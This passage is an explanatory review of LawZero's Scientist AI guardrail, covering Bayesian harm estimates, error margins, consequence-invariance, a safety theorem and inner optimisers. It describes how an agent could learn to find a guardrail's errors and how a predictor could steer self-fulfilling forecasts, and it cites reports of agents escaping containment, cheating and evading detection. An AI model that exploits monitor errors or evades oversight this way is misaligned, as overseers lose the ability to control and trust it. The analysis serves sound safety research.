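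Bengio and colleagues suggest combining these methods with amortised inference, so that a network proposes theories and a slower search improves them. They haven't tested any of this on a harm estimate, since the bandit was small enough for exact calculation. A partial search can still give the guardrail a sound reason to block an action if it finds a plausible theory that predicts serious harm, but failing to find such a theory doesn't rule one out.

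### Averaging over a few relevant statements

Even a perfect search would have to store and run the theories it found. One response is to use partial theories, which are also discussed as an answer to misspecification. In LawZero's July 2026 design, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements, can serve a similar purpose at run time. For each question, it picks a small set of relevant statements, sometimes arranged in a chain or a causal graph, and the predictor samples whether each one is true.

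For the PocketOS deletion, the Explainer might propose "the live database shares this storage" and "a recent copy exists elsewhere". The following probabilities are invented to match the earlier example:

| Shared storage? | Copy elsewhere? | Probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | not needed | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.0235 | 0.19 |
| Yes | No | 0.4465 | 0.99 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the column before it, is 0.45. With only two statements, the system can calculate this exactly. With 50 statements there would be 2^50 combinations, so it samples some of them and averages the results. In the two-statement case, an estimate from 100 samples would have a standard error of about 0.05. The system can also draw several different sets of statements and average over those.

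The predictor can also answer the question directly, without intermediate statements. If its probabilities were consistent, both methods would give the same answer whatever the Explainer proposed. In practice, a network's direct answer may be 0.02 while the average over relevant statements is 0.45, because the direct answer missed the connection between the deletion and the bookings. Bengio and colleagues compare the two methods to fast intuition and slow, explicit reasoning. A large gap between the two answers would be a useful warning that at least one is wrong.

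The method helps only if the Explainer proposes the right statements. If it proposes statements about who created the folder and when, the average may stay at 0.02. The result is also a posterior average, so LawZero's design avoids the search for a cautious theory but gives up the bound that theory provided.

### The error margin

A learned predictor only approximates the posterior, and for a guardrail the worst error is a confident and false "safe". LawZero's paper defines *epistemic caution* to describe how rare such errors are. Let P be the exact posterior probability of some statement and Q the predictor's estimate. For a chosen level ρ, the predictor fails on a query if

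Q < ρ ÷ 2 while P > ρ, or Q > 1 − ρ ÷ 2 while P < 1 − ρ

With ρ = 0.05, an estimate of 0.02 is a failure if the exact probability is 0.08, but an estimate of 0.03 isn't low enough to count as one. An operator who wants to keep the exact probability at or below 0.05 could therefore allow only actions with an estimate below 0.025. This works on every query where the predictor doesn't fail.

A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every level ρ, the share of queries on which it fails tends to zero as training continues. Bengio and colleagues prove that a predictor meets this definition if large errors become rare. Any failure requires an error of more than ρ ÷ 2, so if errors of that size become rare, failures do too. The proof assumes that the predictor converges, so it gives no independent reason to expect convergence. It also doesn't give the amount of training needed to reach a particular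 failure rate.

If someone can bound the error, the operator can subtract that bound from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 and errors of at most 0.02, the guardrail should allow only actions with estimates below 0.03. With errors of up to 0.05, it could allow nothing. Strict thresholds therefore require very accurate predictors. Limiting the total risk to 1 per cent over 25 actions required a threshold of 0.0004 per action, so a predictor with errors of 0.001 would be useless there, though accurate enough for most other purposes.

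The log-odds gate is also sensitive to small errors. In an earlier example, an action raised the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.003. This increased the log-odds by 1.10, which exceeded the margin of 0.7, so the gate blocked the action. If each estimate is off by 0.0005, so that the predictor gives 0.0015 for abstaining and 0.0025 for acting, the increase drops to 0.51 and the gate allows the action. Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative margin, and abstention when uncertainty is large. They also suggest training a separate estimator of the predictor's error, so that the margin could widen where the predictor is unreliable, but they leave this to future work.

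### When the agent chooses the queries

A predictor can satisfy epistemic caution and still be badly wrong on some queries, provided they rarely come up. But the agent's proposals determine which queries the guardrail receives, so queries that are rare in ordinary use may become common.

Suppose the predictor fails on one in 1,000 queries from some reference distribution, such as the actions of ordinary users. If an agent makes no query more than ten times as likely as it is in that distribution, the predictor fails on at most 1 per cent of the agent's queries. If the agent makes some queries 1,000 times as likely, the upper bound rises to 100 per cent and no longer guarantees anything.

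The formal definition uses the distribution of queries that arise in deployment and keeps it fixed while the predictor improves. An agent whose choices adapt to each new version of the predictor changes that distribution every time, so the share of failures needn't tend to zero. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their guarantee.

The agent doesn't have to intend any deception for this to matter. Suppose an estimator wrongly judges 1 per cent of harmful actions safe and 1 per cent of safe actions harmful. The share of harmful actions among those it allows depends on what the agent proposes:

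| Proposals | Harmful actions allowed | Safe actions allowed | Harmful share of allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful, 990 safe | 0.1 | 980 | 0.01% |
| 900 harmful, 100 safe | 9 | 99 | 8% |

If developers also train the agent on tasks where only allowed actions can earn a reward, training will favour actions that get through the guardrail, including harmful ones that the estimator misjudges. Over time, the agent could become good at finding the estimator's errors without being asked to.

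The bounds for exact posteriors don't have this weakness, because they cover every action at once. A learned estimator would need a similar limit on its error for every query an agent might choose, and the average error on test queries can't establish one. Operators can make errors harder to find, but not remove them, by limiting how often an agent may retry, hiding the numerical estimates from it, and sending unfamiliar proposals to a person.

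### More computation and a more capable guardrail

Bengio argues that more computing power could improve safety when an AI has a Bayesian guardrail, although it makes matters worse in most scenarios of AI catastrophe. The added power could bring the guardrail's estimates closer to the exact posterior, even without new data, and so tighten the safety bounds.

This is plausible for errors of calculation. A more accurate predictor needs a smaller margin, so the guardrail can allow more safe actions. A more thorough search for a cautious theory finds dangers that a shorter one misses, which raises the estimate and makes the guardrail stricter. But computation alone can't correct a poor prior or supply missing evidence, so even a perfectly calculated average can be far below the true probability of harm. The agent may also get more computing power, and nobody has shown that the guardrail's errors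 would shrink faster than the agent gets better at finding them.

For this reason, a guardrail may need to be at least as capable as the agent in the areas where it has to approve the agent's work. Suppose an agent submits a long program that deletes data only under an unusual combination of conditions. If the estimator can't follow the program, it might give a low probability of harm because the program looks like many harmless ones. An equally capable estimator that recognised it couldn't follow the program would give a higher probability, and the guardrail would block the program. A less capable guardrail can therefore still be safe if it recognises its limits, but it would block much of the work for which people want a more capable agent. It could still approve some work that is easier to check than to produce. For example, if the agent supplies a proof that a program never deletes anything,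 the estimator may be able to check the proof even if it couldn't have written the program.

In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor needn't be less capable than an ordinary language model. Their training data keep the information in the original text and add labels that separate claims from facts. In principle, one could recover a language model's predictions from the predictor by querying it about every possible next word. They present this as a requirement for future systems and haven't tested it.

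Running such a predictor as a guardrail could also take a lot of computation. Averaging over 20 sets of five statements takes 120 predictions, because each set needs five for the statements and one for the harm. Comparing action with abstention doubles the total to 240 for a single proposed action. LawZero, which according to BetaKit secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments in September 2026, will spend part of the money on computing infrastructure. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' systems. Measuring the guardrail's errors on actions chosen by a capable agent would be more informative than measuring its average accuracy.

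## Whether the risk estimator itself can be trusted

The bounds on harm assume an oracle that calculates its posterior exactly. A real estimator would be a trained neural network, and it would have to be capable enough to judge an advanced agent's plans. If training also gave it aims of its own, it might report low harm estimates for actions that served those aims. Bengio's September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. An estimator built the same way as those agents could have the same faults.

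In LawZero's July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues trace such hidden goals, which they call *implicit agency*, to two stages of training. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, which expresses drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people rate highly, which teaches it to produce effects on people. They propose an estimator trained without either influence and argue that it is unlikely to become dangerous.

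### A predictor without goals

The proposed estimator is part of Scientist AI, which Bengio and twelve co-authors introduced in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed using such systems as monitors and guardrails for agents. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances (the means of acting on the world). The design limits goals and affordances while making the system as intelligent as possible.

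The Predictor, the central component, is a network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It keeps no memory between queries. It can predict how a manipulator would persuade an engineer to switch off a backup without having to persuade anyone itself.

The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, given a prior and a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues require a measure of error, or *loss*, that is zero for the exact posterior and positive for every other predictor. They call the posterior honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, not on the effects of those answers. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor. The data must also separate claims from facts, so that the network learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. For this reason, it wouldn't start from an existing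 language model.

Accuracy alone doesn't rule out hidden aims. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can make his prediction accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

To remove this incentive, the training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. The network can still learn to forecast those effects, and developers can penalise it for inaccurate forecasts.

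The rule also applies when developers choose between finished versions. If a company trained five predictors and kept the one that led to the best results for customers, it would be selecting for consequences. Developers may add observations made after release to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, using rearrangements of the possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if rearranging the questions in the same way doesn't change its answers. The exact posterior has this property because the rearrangement changes neither the prior nor the data. A training process has it if the rearrangement doesn't change the probability of moving from one predictor to another.

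They illustrate the definition with a random walk. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The Predictor publishes a probability of moving up. If that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, the walk then moves up with that probability, so every forecast in this range is correct.

A predictor could use this to steer the walk. If it forecast 3/4 whenever the number was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above, the walk would reach 5 after ten steps on average and then stay nearby. Every forecast would be accurate, so a loss that measured only accuracy would be the same for this predictor as for one that always forecast 1/2.

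Consequence-invariance does distinguish them. Swapping up and down turns each possible future into an equally probable one, so the probability of moving up from 3 must equal the probability of moving down from −3. The steering predictor assigns a probability of 3/4 to moving up from both positions, which violates this equality.

The protection covers only futures that have an equally probable counterpart. As the paper acknowledges, a predictor that steers towards 0 satisfies the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. The mirror symmetry also permits a predictor that pushes the number away from 0 on both sides. The walk would then reach a distance of 10 after about 19 steps on average, instead of 100 without steering. If any large distance from 0 counts as harm, the symmetry gives no protection.

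Real harms are seldom symmetric with their harmless alternatives. For example, losing a customer database and keeping it have different causes and probabilities, so no rearrangement simply exchanges the two. Bengio and colleagues call the number of usable symmetries a critical caveat but don't analyse it. In their safety argument, consequence-invariance mainly supports the claim that training doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors.

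When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the design has the *scaffold* choose between them. The scaffold is ordinary program code that calls the Predictor and uses its answers. It might choose the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. This still steers the world, but by a written rule that people can inspect.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Training might produce a harmful Predictor by accident, even if it doesn't reward causing harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that such an accident is unlikely to lead to harms that require many coordinated mistakes. For example, to help an agent escape human control, the Predictor might have to underestimate the danger of copying files, opening connections and disabling monitors across many separate queries.

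Their numerical example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is gradual, severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. For each user, the guardrail must mistakenly pass 100 dangerous replies, which makes 10,000 mistakes in total. Suppose that one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

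In the paper, this is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network's errors are rarely independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. If one predictor in 1,000 failed to recognise gradual manipulation at all, that single flaw could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the dangerous fraction would be at least 0.001.

The argument also excludes some serious accidents. In the PocketOS case, a single command deleted the database, so one low estimate of harm would have been enough to let it through. Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to harms that need many errors or very large ones, and they place harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes outside its scope. Their theorem therefore covers a predictor that acts as if it had a harmful plan, but not one that misjudges a deletion.

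### The safety theorem

A predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind the log-odds gate, rather than never answering, would raise the odds of harm over the whole deployment by more than a chosen limit. This comparison uses probabilities from the exact posterior.

Theorem 5.26 groups predictors into *loss bands*, each containing predictors with nearly the same loss. It uses two quantities:

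- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

For every step of training, the theorem gives

probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

An invented example with three bands shows where the product comes from:

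| Loss band | Dangerous fraction before training | Dangerous fraction after training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 × 10^−9 | 2 × 10^−9 | 2 times |
| Middle | 4 × 10^−9 | 2 × 10^−7 | 50 times |
| Low | 1 × 10^−9 | 1 × 10^−7 | 100 times |

R_shell is 4 × 10^−9 and C_bad is 100, so the bound is their product, 4 × 10^−7. Before training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall fraction therefore can't exceed the bound, no matter how training distributes predictors among the bands.

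The theorem requires C_bad to be finite, but a finite C_bad can still be far too large to give a useful bound. If the dangerous fraction starts at 10^−12 and training raises it to 1, C_bad is 10^12 and the bound is 1. The result is informative only if C_bad is much smaller than 1 ÷ R_shell, and the mathematics doesn't establish that.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
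| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| Training aims only at the posterior and is consequence-invariant | Required of the design |
| R_shell is small | Argued from the need for coordinated errors |
| C_bad is small | Argued from consequence-invariance |
| The gate is safe when it uses the exact posterior | Assumed, to be checked for each use |

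Developers can't calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. A network with random weights almost never has a low loss, so drawing random networks to count the dangerous predictors in the low-loss bands would be impractical. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching narrow bands of loss for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the search can't confirm that claim even if it finds none.

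There is also no finished system to examine. The paper leaves empirical validation to future work, and LawZero (2026) said in its September funding announcement that Scientist AI was still being developed. As an interim experiment, the paper suggests adapting an existing language model to the new data and loss.

R_shell may be large when the Predictor guards an agent. An untrained network might give a probability of about 0.5 to almost everything. A gate with a fixed threshold of 0.05 would then block every action. The log-odds gate would admit the action, because the probability would be about 0.5 with or without it. If the agent is reckless, almost every untrained predictor is a dangerous guardrail, so R_shell is close to 1 and the theorem gives no useful bound.

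According to Appendix B of the paper, starting near 0.5 makes a false "safe" verdict less likely. This is true for a fixed threshold but not for this gate. The appendix also has a sharper bound that weights each band by the fraction of trained predictors in it. That bound could still be useful, because training should leave few predictors as inaccurate as an untrained network.

### The geometry behind the estimate

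The sharper bound limits the dangerous fraction in a band to

exp[ K_B(t) + K_μ + log N − d × Ψ ]

The last term reflects how rare a dangerous pattern of errors is. The number of dimensions, d, is roughly the number of queries on which a predictor can err, and Ψ measures how unusual the dangerous pattern is in each dimension. The other terms weaken the bound. N is the number of error patterns that could lead to harm, K_μ covers any bias towards such patterns in the random starting weights, and K_B(t) covers any tendency of training to favour them.

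In the simplest case, errors are equally likely to point in any direction. With 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter for the harm, an average of 1 per cent of a predictor's squared error falls in those 100. If a predictor is dangerous only when at least 5 per cent falls there, the rarity term alone limits the dangerous fraction to about 10^−90. Even if the other terms add up to 100, the bound is about 10^−46.

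This calculation depends on how networks err. If 5 per cent of their error typically lies in the harmful directions, the dangerous pattern is common and the rarity term disappears. Networks might well err this way, since harm to people often involves rare events and hidden motives, which are hard to predict. Bengio and colleagues state that the rarity term can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes.

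A proposed test of the training term would take networks with similar losses and check whether information available to the training algorithm, such as gradients, predicts which ones have a harmless stand-in for the dangerous behaviour. A strong association would mean that training could favour dangerous networks by accident.

Readers who reject the assumption about C_bad can turn to a simpler result in Appendix A. If training converges on the posterior, and the gate is safe when it uses the exact posterior, then the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. This result does not cover the predictors that training produces before it converges, and a company might release one of those.

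### Harm according to the truth or the posterior

The 2024 and 2026 results cover different failures:

| | Plausible-set bound (2024) | Theorem 5.26 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability comes from | The true theory | The posterior |
| Estimator | Exact posterior | Trained network that makes errors |
| Gate uses | Highest harm probability among plausible theories | Increase in log-odds from averaged probabilities |
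| Covers | Each action at every time | Risk over the whole deployment |
| Chance of failure comes from | Misleading data | An unlucky training run |
| Main conditions | True theory on the list, small enough α | Small R_shell and C_bad |

The 2026 gate doesn't take a maximum over theories. In the PocketOS case, suppose the storage really is shared with the live database, but misleading data have cut that theory's posterior probability to 0.0001. The theory gives the deletion a 0.95 probability of harm, while every other theory gives it 0.001. If the gate blocks the deletion, the probability of harm is 0.001 under every theory.

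The posterior average for the deletion is about 0.0011. This raises the log-odds by 0.09, well below the margin of 0.7 used earlier, so the 2026 gate allows the deletion even though its true probability of harm is 0.95. A plausible-set gate with α = 0.00005 would keep the shared-storage theory, return 0.95 and block the deletion.

Even a perfectly trained predictor, one that matched the posterior exactly, would allow the deletion. The deletion wouldn't count as dangerous under the theorem, because the theorem defines danger using the same posterior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. Training more predictors and comparing them could reveal that training had distorted one of them, but not that the posterior misses a hazard, because every run on the same data has the same posterior as its target.

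The 2026 design gives up some caution, but it avoids the search for a cautious theory and much of the overcaution such theories cause. It also addresses the danger that the estimator is biased towards some outcome, which the 2024 paper rules out by assuming an exact posterior. Putting the maximum back into the gate would restore some of the lost caution, but it would also bring back the search and block many safe actions again. This still seems worth attempting, at least approximately, for irreversible harms.

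### Hidden optimisers

Training might produce an *inner optimiser*, a process inside the network that searches for ways to achieve some goal. Planning could help a network predict what people and other agents will do, so the network might learn to plan even though nobody rewards it for reaching goals. Such a process could give accurate answers during training and understate harm later.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors doesn't matter. They argue that an inner optimiser can cause serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong estimates, and that predictors with that pattern are rare at every level of loss. They also expect the Predictor's written explanations to expose hidden goals, except where the network can't express its reasoning in words.

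A predictor could badly underestimate some harms with very little increase in its average loss. Suppose it matches the posterior on all but one in ten million training queries, and on those few it gives 0.001 to a harm with a posterior probability of 0.5. Its average logarithmic loss rises by only about 0.0000003, which would be hard to detect among ordinary errors. An agent that found such queries could use them often.

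An inner optimiser also makes coordination easier. The chatbot calculation treats the 10,000 mistakes as independent, but one process with one aim could produce them all, even without memory between queries. The reply therefore depends on how rare such processes are in capable networks and whether training makes them more common. Nobody has measured either. LawZero writes that Scientist AI training "does not produce a schemer", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Consequence-invariance does remove one known reason for such aims to develop, which is an advantage over rewarding a model for its effects on people.

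### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program can turn a predictor into an agent. It lists 1,000 possible commands, asks the predictor how likely each one is to raise profits, and runs the one with the highest probability. The combined system pursues profit even though the Predictor has no goal. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises this objection and concludes that keeping such programs away from the Predictor is a governance problem that no theorem about training can settle. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critique posted on LessWrong in 2025, similarly argues that the Scientist AI proposal neglects the consequences of success and will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

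The 2026 paper accepts that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. It therefore proposes keeping the goals in scaffold code that people can audit, and having the gate check what the system releases. In LawZero's hypothetical example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent probability that they would and a 30 per cent probability that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

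This protects only those who use the Predictor through the gate. Someone who copied the network could remove the gate, and an honest predictor would be more useful to them than a dishonest one. This objection matters less when the Predictor is used only as a guardrail, because an operator who wants to block harmful actions has a reason to keep the gate and needs the Predictor only to estimate harm. The paper leaves misuse and the safety of agents built on the Predictor to other work.

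*AI Safety* (September 2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system of checks. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, while other, partly independent controls would verify the result and limit what the agent could do. Independence matters because a second predictor trained towards the same posterior would miss the same hazards. A technical limit that stops the agent from deleting live storage doesn't depend on a risk estimate.

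### Learning causes without acting

An estimator that never acts might also fail to learn what actions do. According to *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that causal inference is impossible without action. Passive observation does often fail to show what causes what.

A learner doesn't have to act itself if it has records of what others did. The Predictor's data would include medical trials, replicated experiments, the outputs of programs and past uses of tools. Bengio and colleagues also require training on questions about interventions, and they assume that the causes behind past records will work the same way in future. If more evidence is needed, the scaffold or a person can run a search or an experiment and give the result to the Predictor as context. The Predictor then learns from the action without being rewarded for the action's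 effects.

These records can still mislead. Suppose engineers deleted 10,000 storage blocks over several years and ten deletions did harm, a rate of 0.001. If the engineers deleted only blocks they had already checked, that rate is little help in estimating the risk from an agent that deletes blocks without checking. A good posterior would keep the theory that checking matters, and one controlled test on unchecked copies could confirm it. Without such a test, the data might leave that theory with a low weight, and a gate that averages over theories would then give little weight to the harm it predicts.
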